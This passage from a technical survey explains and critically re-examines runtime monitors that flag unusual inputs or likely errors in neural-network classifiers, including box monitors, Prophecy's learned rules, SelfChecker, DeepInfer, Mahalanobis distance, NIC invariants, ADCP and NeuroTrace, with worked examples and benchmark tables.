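where rᵢ is the radius of the cluster's box for neuron i. In the cluster of plain sevens, n₁ has centre 5 and radius 1, so an activation of 7 is at distance 2. The monitor uses the nearest cluster of the predicted class and gives a warning if the distance exceeds a threshold, which starts at 1.

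If the person confirms the network's prediction, the warning was a false alarm. When too many warnings for a class are false, the monitor updates the cluster centres and raises the threshold for that class. If the prediction was wrong, the system stores the correct label. Once it has enough examples of a new class (300 for MNIST), it retrains the end of the network to recognise that class and builds new clusters for it.

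Lukina and colleagues started with networks that knew half the classes in each dataset, and limited the number of questions the monitor could ask. They compared their distance with ordinary boxes and with a monitor that gives a warning when the network's highest softmax probability is below 0.9. The table shows precision, the share of warnings that were correct:

| Dataset | Distance | Boxes | Softmax probability |
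|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GTSRB | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The distance monitor did best on four of the five datasets. Random warnings had a precision of 0.50 on Fashion-MNIST, so the boxes were barely better than chance there. Only the distance monitor could adjust its threshold during the test, which gave it an advantage. Precision also doesn't measure how many new objects a monitor missed.

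The retrained networks were often much less accurate than networks trained on all the classes from the start. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54%, compared with 79%, though on MNIST it was 97%, compared with 99%. The method also needs someone who knows the right label and can give it immediately, which is unrealistic for a moving car.

### Counting the broken intervals

An ordinary box monitor rejects an input whether one activation falls slightly outside its interval or all of them fall far outside. It has no single threshold to vary, so Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024), in *Monitizer*, could not calculate an AUROC for it when they compared 19 monitors. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, solve this by counting how many activations fall outside their intervals in each box of the predicted class and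 using the lowest count as the score. In the example, (3, 2, 3, 2) falls outside all four intervals of both boxes, so it scores 4. A plain 7 with activations (5, 3, 0, 2) falls outside only the interval for n₄ in the first box and scores 1.

Yahiaoui and colleagues also extend boxes to convolutional layers. For each filter, they record the smallest and largest response anywhere in the image and the share of positions where the response is positive. Across several layers, this produces many variables, and clustering works poorly in so many dimensions. They therefore cluster the inputs by which neurons are on or, in convolutional networks, by each filter's share of positive responses, and use the full set of variables only for the boxes. They report that this separates familiar from unfamiliar images well on standard benchmarks.

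Box monitors have also been used on models other than classifiers. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses a box monitor and two other checks with a model that locates runways in images for aircraft landing. One of the other checks verifies that the aircraft is within its specified operating conditions, and the second compares simple image properties, such as brightness and saturation, with the ranges seen in training.

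### Relations between neurons

A box treats each neuron separately, so it can't detect a broken relation between neurons. Suppose two neurons range from 0 to 10 in training and always stay within 0.1 of each other. The pair (9, 1) violates this relation, but a single box accepts it because both values are between 0 and 10. Ten clusters along the diagonal would give boxes about 1 unit wide, which would reject (9, 1) but still accept pairs that differ by almost 1. A pattern monitor records which neurons are on together, but it also accepts (9, 1) because both neurons are on.

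Henzinger and colleagues also tried octagons, which add limits on the sum and difference of every pair of neurons, like Daikon's ranges for x + y and x − y. In the example, the difference between the two neurons is always between −0.1 and 0.1 in training, so an octagon rejects (9, 1), where the difference is 8. On MNIST, octagons on one layer took 121 seconds, while boxes on four layers took 2 seconds. The boxes also detected more and raised fewer false alarms, but this may be because they covered more layers, so the result doesn't show that relations between neurons are unimportant.

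Octagons still miss relations that only appear among three or more neurons. Models that learn how activations vary together can capture some of these. For example, *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks* (Berthier, Alshareef et al., 2021) uses a network of conditional probabilities to represent how features of neighbouring layers depend on each other.

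## Learning rules from activations that predict the output

Rules connect patterns of activations to properties of the network's output. A record of familiar activations can show that a new input is unusual, but it doesn't make this connection. One rule might be that if neurons 2 and 5 are on and neuron 7 is off, the network outputs the digit 3. In software terms, the pattern is a precondition and the output property is a postcondition. Gopinath and colleagues introduced a method for learning such rules in 2019 and released it in 2025 as a tool called Prophecy.

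### From recordings to rules

The user chooses a property P of the output, such as "the predicted class is 1". Prophecy runs the network on many inputs, records the activations of one layer, and labels each recording by whether P held. It then fits a decision tree, a classifier that tests one neuron at a time, like the decision diagrams in the previous section. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions on neurons. If P held for every recorded input that follows a path, the path is pure and becomes a rule. Prophecy discards paths where P held for only some of the inputs.

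Formally, a pattern σ requires some neurons to be on and some to be off, and leaves the rest free. With F(X) as the network's output on input X, the rule is

for every X: σ(X) ⇒ P(F(X))

The formal definition of support is the probability that an input satisfies σ, which the researchers estimate by counting recorded inputs. Large networks often make it impossible to prove the rule for every X, so they also define a weaker version:

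E[P(F(X)) | σ(X)] ≥ τ

This requires P to hold for at least a share τ of the inputs that satisfy the pattern. Unlike the strict rule, it depends on which inputs the network receives, so the share can fall below τ if the inputs change, even if the network stays the same.

The small network from the first section shows how this works. Gopinath and colleagues use these five inputs and the property "the predicted class is 1":

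| Input | a₁ | a₂ | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

Their tree asks about a₁ first:

```
a1 on?
  no:  not class 1
  yes: a2 on?
    no:  class 1
    yes: mixed
```

The path to "class 1" gives the rule that the network predicts class 1 whenever a₁ is on and a₂ is off. The rule has a support of 2, and the first section showed from the weights that it holds for all inputs.

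A tree that split on a₂ first would produce a shorter rule. Both recorded inputs with a₂ off belong to class 1, so the tree would stop there, and the rule would be that the output is class 1 whenever a₂ is off. This rule also fits all five recordings and has the same support, but it is false. On the input (−3, 1), both neurons are off and both scores are 0, so class 1 doesn't have the higher score.

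The choice of layer also matters. No on/off pattern in layer 1 explains why (1, 0) belongs to class 1, but in layer 2 the pattern "b₁ on, b₂ off" covers it. That pattern nearly restates the answer, because y₁ is b₁ − b₂. The researchers point out that a rule from a layer too near the output may cover every input with that output and reveal little.

### Proving a rule

The researchers check a rule with a solver, a program that searches for an input that satisfies the pattern but violates P. The rule is false if the solver finds such an input, and proved if the solver establishes that none exists. For a rule about the predicted class, the solver runs one search for each rival class. The 2019 version used the solver Reluplex, and the 2025 tool uses Marabou.

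Given the false rule about a₂, a solver could return the counterexample (−3, 1). The 2019 method would then strengthen the rule by adding the status of each neuron that had the same status on all recorded inputs satisfying the rule. Here a₁ was on for both inputs, so the new rule requires a₁ on and a₂ off, and the solver can prove this rule. If the strengthened rule also fails, the method fixes every neuron in the layer to the status it had on one recorded input and tries once more.

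The 2025 tool by Gopinath and colleagues takes the training inputs that satisfy the rule and finds the smallest and largest value of each input coordinate and of each activation in the layer. The solver looks for counterexamples only within those ranges, which makes the search easier. The proof therefore doesn't cover inputs outside the ranges, even if they satisfy the rule.

In the example, the box comes from (0, −1) and (1, −1). In this box, x₁ is between 0 and 1, x₂ is −1, and a₁ is between 1 and 2. The false rule about a₂ has the same two supporting inputs, so it has the same box. Since a₁ is on throughout the box, a search there would find no counterexample and would confirm the false rule without reaching (−3, 1).

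If the search in the box fails or runs out of time, the tool fixes the layer's activations to those of one recorded input and tries again. If that also fails, it fixes the input as well. This last attempt always succeeds because it amounts to running the network on one input whose output is already known, so a user needs to know which step produced the proof.

In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues contrasted their rules with the invariants of the NIC detector, which they regard as properties of a set of inputs rather than of the network. The contrast is right for rules proven for all inputs, but a rule that only fits the recordings, or holds only in a box around them, still depends on the choice of inputs.

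### Two rules for handwritten digits

The first section gave the support and test precision of two rules that the 2025 tool learned for MNIST. Their postcondition was that the network correctly classifies an image as a certain digit. In the table, precision is the share of images satisfying the rule that also satisfy the postcondition, and recall is the share of correctly classified images of that digit that satisfy the rule.

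| | Rule for 5 | Rule for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the layer | 10 | 32 |
| Support | 4,332 | 917 |
| Training recall | 80.9% | 15.7% |
| Test precision | 100% | 94.7% |
| Test recall | 78.2% | 18.4% |
| Proof in the box | against all nine other digits | against six other digits |
| Time | 15 seconds | 20 minutes |

The table omits training precision because it is always 100%. Prophecy keeps only pure paths, so perfect training precision is not evidence that a rule is good.

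The rule for 5 is less informative than its figures suggest. It applies to the network's last dense layer, which has ten neurons, so their values are presumably the scores for the ten digits. The rule requires neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and sets upper limits for the other nine. Eight of those limits are below 2,202.6, so only neuron 9, with a limit of 2,664, could have a higher score than neuron 5. This probably explains the high support and the quick proof.

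The rule for 2 comes from one layer earlier, so it explains more of how the network reaches its answer, but it is also harder to prove. Marabou ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3, finding neither a proof nor a counterexample for those three.

Even the complete proof for 5 covers only images inside the box. The corners of MNIST images are always blank, so a 5 with a speck of dirt in one corner lies outside it. The proof also concerns only what the network predicts. An image inside the box may not look like a 5 to a person, and the solver cannot check this.

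### Putting rules to use

Rules are easier to interpret when the network's inputs are named quantities. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues studied a network from ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its inputs include the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and both speeds. The researchers took a rule from the second layer and looked for the smallest set of input values that guarantees the rule holds. They found that at a certain distance and certain angles, the two speeds made no difference to the advice "clear of conflict". Experts on the system confirmed this and said it was new to them. Expressing a rule in terms of inputs gives it a meaning that the neurons lack, but this is much less practical for an image with hundreds of pixels.

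The researchers also used rules as intermediate steps in proofs of safety requirements. One requirement was that the network advise "clear of conflict" for all inputs in a certain region. The researchers split this proof in two using a rule in the fifth layer, with a support of 109,417 out of 384,221 inputs. They proved first that every input in the region satisfies the rule, and then that the rule implies the advice. To make the second proof succeed, they had to fix the status of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The two proofs together took 7 minutes, compared with 31 for a direct proof. The solver had failed to prove another requirement in 12 hours. When the researchers split that proof into parts that ran in parallel, the longest part took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

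Even without proofs, the rules can be used to stop the computation early. If an input satisfies a rule at an early layer, the program returns the rule's answer and skips the remaining layers. On an MNIST network, rules that were at least 98% accurate on 5,000 validation images cut computing time by 22%. Accuracy fell from 99.43% to 99.03%, which raised the number of errors per 10,000 images from 57 to 97.

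Prophecy's developers and their colleagues have also used its rules to repair networks, measure how thoroughly a test set exercises a network, and detect inputs with a hidden trigger that an attacker planted during training.

### More activations than images

The 2025 paper also tests Prophecy on CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies a picture by picking the caption that fits it best. CLIP was right on 98.12% of 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks. Gopinath and colleagues used all 97 pictures it got wrong and 400 it got right. For each picture, they recorded one layer's 263,168 activations, 1,024 at each of 257 positions. Prophecy then looked for rules that predict whether CLIP's answer is correct.

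The supports and percentages in the paper imply that the training set had 348 pictures (300 correct, 48 incorrect) and the test set 149 (100 correct, 49 incorrect). This makes it possible to compare the rules with the base rate, the share of all test pictures that belong to each group:

| Rule predicts that CLIP is | Conditions | Training precision | Test precision | Base rate in test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
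| correct | 6 | 277 of 277 (100%) | 69 of 103 (67.0%) | 67.1% |
| incorrect | 3 | 21 of 21 (100%) | 4 of 11 (36.4%) | 32.9% |

The rule for correct answers does no better than assuming that CLIP is always right. The rule for errors selected 11 pictures, 4 of which CLIP got wrong, while 11 pictures drawn at random would contain 3.6 errors on average. The researchers say that the rules show potential for capturing the logic behind the model's behaviour, but these results don't support that.

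Coincidence is a sufficient explanation for the perfect training precision. Suppose that none of the activations had anything to do with CLIP's errors. For any one activation, the chance that its five highest values all belong to misclassified pictures would be

48/348 × 47/347 × 46/346 × 45/345 × 44/344 ≈ 0.00004

The same is true of its five lowest values. With 263,168 activations, there are 526,336 such opportunities, so about 22 would succeed by chance. A tree that chooses the best activation at every step will find these and combine them. Daikon has the same multiple-testing problem with its millions of candidates, but it at least applies a coincidence test, whereas Prophecy relies on held-out data to reveal accidental rules. If the researchers had recorded a single position, with 1,024 activations, the expected number of chance successes would have been below 0.1.

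They also tried dividing the pictures into four groups: cars and trucks, each classified correctly or incorrectly. The rule for correctly classified cars was right for 26 of 44 test pictures, or 59%, compared with that group's base rate of 34%. But CLIP classified 70% of the test cars correctly, so a rule that only recognised cars would have scored 70%. The tree probably learned something about cars and trucks but little or nothing about CLIP's errors.

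This problem is less severe for the digit rules, which were fitted to 60,000 training images and could use only 10 or 32 neurons.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

Prophecy can also serve as a run-time monitor. At several layers, it learns rules that predict whether the network's answer is correct or incorrect, and each layer votes on a new input. If the vote is tied, the result is "uncertain". Unlike the monitors that record familiar patterns, it needs examples of the network's mistakes.

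*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) presents SelfChecker, a tool that checks whether a network's inner layers agree with its final answer. For each layer and class, SelfChecker estimates the density of the training activations by placing a small bell curve on every recorded vector and adding up the curves. A layer's prediction for a new input is the class with the highest density at that input's activations. SelfChecker raises an alarm if most of the layers predict a different class from the network's final answer. In one example from the paper, a network classified a 6 as a 1, while its three layers predicted 1, 6 and 6, so SelfChecker would raise an alarm and suggest 6.

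Not every layer is useful, so the tool tries different combinations of layers on validation data and keeps the best one for each class. On four image datasets, it raised an alarm for 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones. Xiao and colleagues assume that inputs in deployment resemble the training and validation data.

*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) introduces DeepInfer, which works backwards from the output instead of recording activations. It starts with a condition on the output and calculates, layer by layer, what the input must satisfy for that condition to hold. For example, if a layer computes y = 2x + 1 and y must be at least 5, then x must be at least 2. Real networks require approximations. At run time, DeepInfer counts how many input features violate their conditions and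 compares the count with thresholds from validation data.

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tried to reproduce the published results for SelfChecker and DeepInfer, then compared both with Prophecy. Two of Prophecy's developers took part in the study. Only one network was available for SelfChecker, an image classifier for CIFAR-10, and the results closely matched the originals. SelfChecker caught 1,251 of the network's 1,955 errors (64%) and raised false alarms on 239 of its 8,045 correct predictions (3%). DeepInfer's results matched for 8 of 29 networks. Its published scripts differed from network to network, and some read precomputed values from a file.

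DeepInfer initially failed on images, and SelfChecker failed on tables of numbers such as bank records, so the researchers modified both tools. Prophecy ran on both kinds of data without changes.

To compare the tools, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of misclassified inputs that a tool flags and FN the number it misses. FP is the number of correctly classified inputs it flags and TN the number it leaves alone. A value of 1 means perfect detection and 0 means no better than chance. The paper gives these results:

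| Tool | Average over 29 networks for tabular data | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfer | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| SelfChecker | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Prophecy | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Prophecy did badly on CIFAR-10 probably because the network made few mistakes on its training data, so the tree had few errors to learn from. When the researchers balanced the correct and incorrect examples, its coefficient rose to 0.50.

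However, many of these figures are doubtful because the counts behind them don't fit the definitions. TP + FN should equal the number of misclassified inputs, which is 1,955 for the CIFAR-10 network. It does for SelfChecker, but the sum is 4,401 for DeepInfer and 1,860 for Prophecy. For both of those tools, TP + TN equals 8,045, the number of images the network classified correctly. "True" and "false" in their counts may therefore refer to whether the network was right, not whether the tool was. If so, DeepInfer's coefficient on CIFAR-10 would be 0.22 instead of 0.63, and Prophecy's would be 0.20 before balancing and 0.47 after.

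SelfChecker's counts for tabular data have a similar problem. They imply 538 misclassified bank customers even for networks that misclassified only about 200. These problems make the averages for tabular data unreliable, along with the paper's conclusion that DeepInfer performs best overall. SelfChecker's result on CIFAR-10 is consistent with the definitions and is not affected.

SelfChecker took 32 minutes and about 41 GB of memory to analyse the CIFAR-10 training data, while Prophecy took 2 minutes and 4 GB. Pinconschi and colleagues note that monitors built from training data apply mainly to new inputs from the same distribution, and the study tested only such inputs.

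### Treating activations as signals

In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan (2026) trains a monitor to detect errors by a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94% accuracy, using features of its activations that resemble those engineers extract from sound. At five points between the classifier's early and late layers, the monitor computes 112 numbers that describe how rapidly the activations vary across the image at several scales, and statistics such as their mean and variance. A small recurrent network processes the five sets of numbers in order and estimates the probability that the classifier is wrong.

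The monitor is based on the idea that the mix of slow and rapid variation changes more from layer to layer when the classifier makes a mistake. Arunan calls this change spectral drift. It averaged 6.99 for wrong predictions and 6.86 for correct ones, but within each group it typically varied by about 1. The difference is statistically significant because there were 10,000 images, but it is too small to help much with individual predictions. If drift is normally distributed, it would give an AUROC of only about 0.55 by itself.

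The full monitor had AUROCs of 0.91, 0.50 and 0.96 over three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The average was 0.79, and one run did no better than chance. Removing the features that measure drift raised the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.96, which suggests that the monitor does not depend on drift. With a smaller classifier, the AUROC was 0.52.

Even the successful runs may be misleading. Arunan trained and evaluated the monitor on the classifier's mistakes in the validation set, without describing any separation between the training and evaluation examples. A classifier with 94% accuracy makes about 600 mistakes on 10,000 images, and the monitor has 1.3 million parameters, enough to memorise them. The results for the comparison methods are also strange. One method scored 0.33, so reversing its scores would have given 0.67, better than any of the other six.

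## Learning the distribution of activations within and between layers

A model of the joint distribution of activations can detect unusual combinations that a box monitor can miss because each activation is normal on its own. Fitting the model requires only ordinary inputs, not examples of the network's mistakes.

Suppose two neurons in a layer each have mean 0 and variance 1 on the recorded inputs, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. Two new inputs produce activations (2, 2) and (2, −2). Each value is only two standard deviations from the mean, so a box monitor accepts both inputs. But the neurons almost never move this far in opposite directions, so a good model of their joint distribution should reject (2, −2).

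### A distance that allows for correlation

The squared Mahalanobis distance of an activation vector x is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the mean of the recorded vectors, Σ is their covariance matrix, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. For two neurons with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, this becomes

d² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

For (2, 2), the result is (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, or about 4.2. For (2, −2), it is (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, or 80.

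The difference comes from the variance of the recorded vectors along each principal component, which is 1.9 in the direction in which both neurons rise together and 0.1 at right angles to it. Both points have a squared Euclidean distance of 8 from the mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides this by the variance in the point's direction, which gives 8 / 1.9 ≈ 4.2 for (2, 2) and 8 / 0.1 = 80 for (2, −2). If the activations follow a normal distribution, about 12% of ordinary inputs are at least as far from the mean as (2, 2) by this measure, and about 4 in a billion billion are at least as far as (2, −2).

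The distance also grows with the number of neurons. On the recorded inputs, d² averages about 2 for a pair of neurons and about 4,096 for a vector of 4,096 coordinates, so each layer needs its own threshold. Large layers need many samples because the distance is most sensitive to directions in which the recordings hardly vary, and a small sample gives poor estimates of those variances. With fewer samples than neurons, some of the variances are zero and Σ has no inverse, so the analyst has to keep only the largest principal components or add a small constant to every variance.

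A single mean doesn't suit a classifier, because each class produces different activations. In 2018, Lee and colleagues introduced a detector that calculates a separate mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all of them. It scores a new input by its distance to the nearest class mean. In the example, if a second class had its mean at (2.5, −1.5), the squared distance from that mean to the point (2, −2) would be only 0.26, and the point would look normal. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* lists this detector among those that also use adversarial examples in training.

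The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms one oval cloud around its mean. If the sevens form two clusters, with and without a crossbar, their mean lies in the empty space between the clusters. An input at that mean has a distance of zero, the best possible score, even though it resembles neither kind of 7.

### What a one-class support vector machine does

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) can learn a more flexible boundary. It usually measures the similarity of two vectors as

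K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / s²)

This similarity is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. The constant s determines how quickly it falls. With s = 1, two vectors at distance 0.5 have a similarity of 0.78, and two at distance 3 have about 0.0001.

During fitting, the SVM selects some of the recorded vectors, called support vectors, and gives each a weight. A new vector's score is the weighted sum of its similarities to the support vectors. If the score is below a threshold, the new vector is outside the boundary. Support vectors far from the new vector add almost nothing to its score, so the boundary can enclose two clusters separately and leave out the space between them.

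The analyst chooses a setting ν, which limits the share of recorded vectors that may fall outside the boundary. With ν = 0.1, the SVM may leave out up to about 10% of them. If s is very small, the boundary shrinks to a tiny separate region around each recorded vector, and if s is very large, it becomes a single loose region.

### Two kinds of invariant

Ma and colleagues use one-class SVMs in NIC, their detector with two assertions for each layer. NIC stands for "neural-network invariant checking", after invariant checking, a method of detecting attacks on software. The value invariant is the assertion about the activations within a layer, and the provenance invariant is the one about how one layer's activity leads to the next layer's.

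They illustrate this with a network that has two classes. Class A inputs turn on neurons 1, 2 and 3 in one layer, then 6 and 7 in the next. Class B inputs turn on 2, 3 and 4, then 7 and 8. An attacker alters a class A input so that the network classifies it as B, and the altered input turns on 1, 2 and 3, then 7 and 8. This violates a provenance invariant because each layer's pattern occurs with ordinary inputs, but the combination does not. Another altered input violates a value invariant. It turns on the same neurons as an ordinary class B input, but with such unusual values that the network outputs A.

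NIC learns both kinds from unaltered inputs that the network classifies correctly:

1. Run the inputs through the network and store the activations of every layer.
2. Fit a one-class SVM to each layer's activations. This is the layer's value invariant.
3. Train a probe for each layer, a small classifier that predicts the input's class from that layer's activations. The network's own weights stay fixed.
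4. For each pair of consecutive layers, join the outputs of their two probes into one vector, and fit a one-class SVM to these vectors. This is the pair's provenance invariant.

The probes keep the provenance invariants small. One network that Ma and colleagues tested had a layer of 802,816 neurons. Two layers of that size would give a one-class model more than 1.6 million variables, far too many to fit well. With ten classes, two probes give it only 20. The drawback is that the invariant now describes only how the two layers' predictions occur together, not which neurons in one layer activate which neurons in the next.

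For example, suppose a network distinguishes birds, bats and dogs. An early layer may detect wings, fur and teeth, and its probe may predict "bat" for some birds. The next layer's probe may then correctly predict "bird". The recordings therefore contain the sequence "bat, bird" but hardly ever "dog, bird", so an input that produces "dog, bird" is suspicious.

When NIC checks a new input, each one-class SVM estimates the probability that the input is ordinary. A final one-class SVM combines these probabilities into a joint decision. Ma and colleagues don't explain how they trained this final model.

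A network with R hidden layers needs R value invariants and R − 1 provenance invariants, or 2R − 1 in total. A network with 16 hidden layers therefore needs 31 one-class models, plus 16 probes and the final model. The checks nevertheless added less than 10% to the running time of small networks and 18% to 28% to that of large ones, because NIC reuses activations that the network has already computed.

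Ma and colleagues also examined a face-recognition network that an attacker had trained to misidentify anyone pictured with a certain patch. For an ordinary photograph of one person, the probes at layers 17 and 18 typically both identified that person, with probabilities of about 0.89 and 0.90. When the patch was present, the layer 17 probe still assigned the right person a probability of 0.87, but the layer 18 probe assigned someone else 0.93. This clearly violated the provenance invariant, and it also violated the value invariant for layer 18. But NIC could not distinguish a network that someone had tampered with from one that was simply vulnerable to such images.

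### The original evaluation

Ma and colleagues tested NIC with 11 kinds of attack on 13 networks, using 100 altered images for each attack on each network. NIC detected more than 90% of the altered images in nearly every case, and often all of them. The rate of false alarms depended on the images:

| Images | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| LFW (faces) | 2.4% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.5% to 3.8% |
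| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3.8% to 4.2% |
| ImageNet (a large, varied collection of photographs) | 7.2% to 15.9% |

NIC wrongly flags up to about one in six ordinary photographs. Ma and colleagues attribute the higher false positive rates on ImageNet to its larger and more varied images.

They also tested each kind of invariant separately. These are the detection rates for a CIFAR-10 network:

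| How the attack changed the image | Provenance invariants only | Value invariants only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight changes to many pixels | 52% to 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Large changes to a few pixels | 94% to 100% | 58% to 68% | 94% to 100% |

Slightly changing many pixels shifts many activations in the first few layers, and the value invariants detect these shifts. Most neurons in those layers are on for any image, so the on/off patterns reveal much less. Changing a few pixels leaves most activations unchanged but can turn on features that later layers associate with another class.

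Using both kinds of invariant catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. On this network, the false-alarm rate was 2.6% with the provenance invariants, 1.2% with the value invariants, and 3.8% with both. The combined rate is exactly the sum of the two separate rates, both here and for the other networks in the comparison. This suggests that NIC in effect flagged an image whenever either kind of invariant failed, and that the two kinds rarely flagged the same harmless image.

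The results also depend heavily on the type of one-class model. On an MNIST network, the SVM with the similarity function above detected every altered image. With a linear boundary, it detected between 8% and 34% of them for most attacks, and a nearest-neighbour method never detected more than 26%. Ma and colleagues don't give the false-alarm rates of these alternatives, so part of the gap could come from different thresholds.

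Detectors of this kind become less reliable when someone designs inputs with the detector in mind.

### Independent tests of NIC

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* compares NIC with seven other detectors on newly trained networks. On MNIST, NIC detected an average of 99.84% of altered images across 19 attack settings, the highest rate of the eight, but its false-alarm rate was 10.12%. The second-place detector caught 94.61% of altered images with a false-alarm rate of 5.27%.

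That false-alarm rate results mostly from the settings. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* uses ν = 0.1 in its final one-class SVM, so up to about a tenth of the training examples can fall outside the SVM's boundary. On CIFAR-10, the rate was almost the same, at 10.08%.

On CIFAR-10, NIC performed much worse against FGSM, a standard attack. It detected 43.64% of the altered images when the attack could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, 58.48% when the limit was 16, and 87.32% when it was 32. Ma and colleagues had reported 100% for the same attack on CIFAR-10, with fewer false alarms. At the lowest limit, NIC ranked fourth of the eight detectors. The best detected 87.59%, but it was trained on adversarial examples.

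The reviewers kept only the 5,000 largest principal components of very large layers, which may have removed directions in which altered images stand out. Some of the reviewers had also helped develop two of the eight detectors, including the one that did best at the lowest limit.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, compared NIC with a new detector of their own and found even lower detection rates:

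| Test of NIC | False-alarm rate | Detection on MNIST | Detection on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 2.5% to 4.2% | 100% | 91% to 100% |
| *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* | about 10% | 99.84% on average | 44% to 87% (FGSM) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 5% | 16% to 70% | 20% to 83% |

The disagreement on MNIST must come from the networks, the attacks or the way each group rebuilt NIC, because different thresholds can't explain it. A detector that catches nearly every altered image at a false-alarm rate of 10% must have an AUROC of at least about 0.90, but Zhao and colleagues measured AUROCs for NIC as low as 0.71.

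Researchers who test a competing method also have less reason to tune it carefully than its inventors had, and NIC leaves many choices open, including the settings of dozens of one-class models and the rule that combines them. The original figures are therefore probably too optimistic for someone who builds NIC from the published description, but these tests don't show how well a carefully tuned version would do.

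### Following one neuron through each layer

A provenance invariant covers only two neighbouring layers. Zhao and colleagues propose a detector, ADCP (anomaly detection based on critical paths), that models all the layers together but uses only one neuron from each. They call such a selection of neurons a path. In a convolutional layer, they use the average activation of one filter instead of a single neuron.

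A path through a 16-layer network has only 16 activations, so a one-class model is easy to fit. The difficulty is choosing the path, since even five layers of 100 neurons contain 10 billion possible paths. ADCP searches for a good path for each class:

1. Choose a random neuron from each layer.
2. Fit a one-class model to the activations of these neurons on the training images of the class. The model is equivalent to the one-class SVM described above.
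3. Score a mixture of ordinary and abnormal images. Set the threshold so that 95% of the ordinary images pass, and count how many of the abnormal ones fail.
4. Replace the neuron in one randomly chosen layer and repeat steps 2 and 3. Keep the new neuron if more abnormal images fail.

Zhao and colleagues make 5,000 such replacements for each path and find 21 paths per class. The 21 models for the predicted class vote on each new image. Combining paths helps because they detect somewhat different images, and the first three bring most of the benefit.

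The method tests thousands of paths and keeps the one that works best on a particular set of abnormal images, so it matters which images that set contains. Zhao and colleagues tried two versions. One chose its paths using all five attacks in the study, and the other used only FGSM. The table gives average detection rates for the four other attacks on five networks, with 5% false alarms:

| Detector | Average detection rate |
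|---|---|
| ADCP, paths chosen with all five attacks | 86% |
| ADCP, paths chosen with FGSM only | 66% |
| Mahalanobis distance on the last layer's class scores | 63% |
| NIC | 37% |

When ADCP was given no examples of the attacks in advance, its average advantage over a simple Mahalanobis distance on a single layer almost disappeared. Its detection rate also varied widely between attacks. On one network, the version given only FGSM examples detected 96% of the images from one attack and less than 18% from each of two others.

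Even these figures may be too high, because Zhao and colleagues chose paths using ordinary images from the test set and also set the final thresholds on test images. ADCP also detected at least 90% of images from unfamiliar datasets, but some of those datasets had supplied the abnormal images used to choose the paths.

The search is slow. The 5,000 replacements took 96 minutes for the MNIST network and 8.5 hours for the slowest network. A classifier with ten classes needs 210 paths, so if the timings are for a single path, finding all the paths for MNIST would take about two weeks on one machine.

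ADCP can therefore detect a relation that spans many layers, which NIC can represent only indirectly through a chain of layer pairs. But ADCP ignores most of the neurons. It also needs abnormal images to select which neurons to monitor, whereas NIC has the important advantage of needing no abnormal examples. ADCP does fit its one-class models to ordinary images only.

### Turning a run into a graph

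*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida et al., 2026) keeps far more of the network and also records how its parts connect. It turns each run of a network into a graph, called an inference provenance graph. Each node represents a neuron or, in a convolutional layer, a channel (the output of one filter), and stores summary statistics of the activation, such as its mean and the share of zeros. The graph leaves out nodes with very low activation. An edge connects two nodes if the output of one contributes to the other, and carries a value derived from the network's weights.

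The average graph for a 20-layer CIFAR-10 classifier has 2,330 nodes and about 109,000 edges. A graph neural network learns to distinguish the graphs of ordinary images from those of adversarial ones. It updates each node three times using the average of its neighbours, then averages all the nodes and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial.

Ben Hmida and colleagues first trained and tested a separate detector for each of six attacks, using 1,600 graphs for training and 400 for testing. The detectors correctly classified 96.75% to 99% of the test graphs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they caught 89% to 99% of the adversarial images. A single detector trained on all six attacks was correct at least 99.75% of the time. On two networks that detect malicious software, the method made no mistakes, although each test used only one attack.

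A harder test is whether a detector recognises attacks that were not in its training data. Ben Hmida and colleagues trained one detector on attacks that use the network's weights and tested it on attacks that don't, then did the reverse with a second detector. The detectors were right in 96.67% to 100% of cases. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 60 graphs per attack, in which case 96.67% would mean two mistakes.

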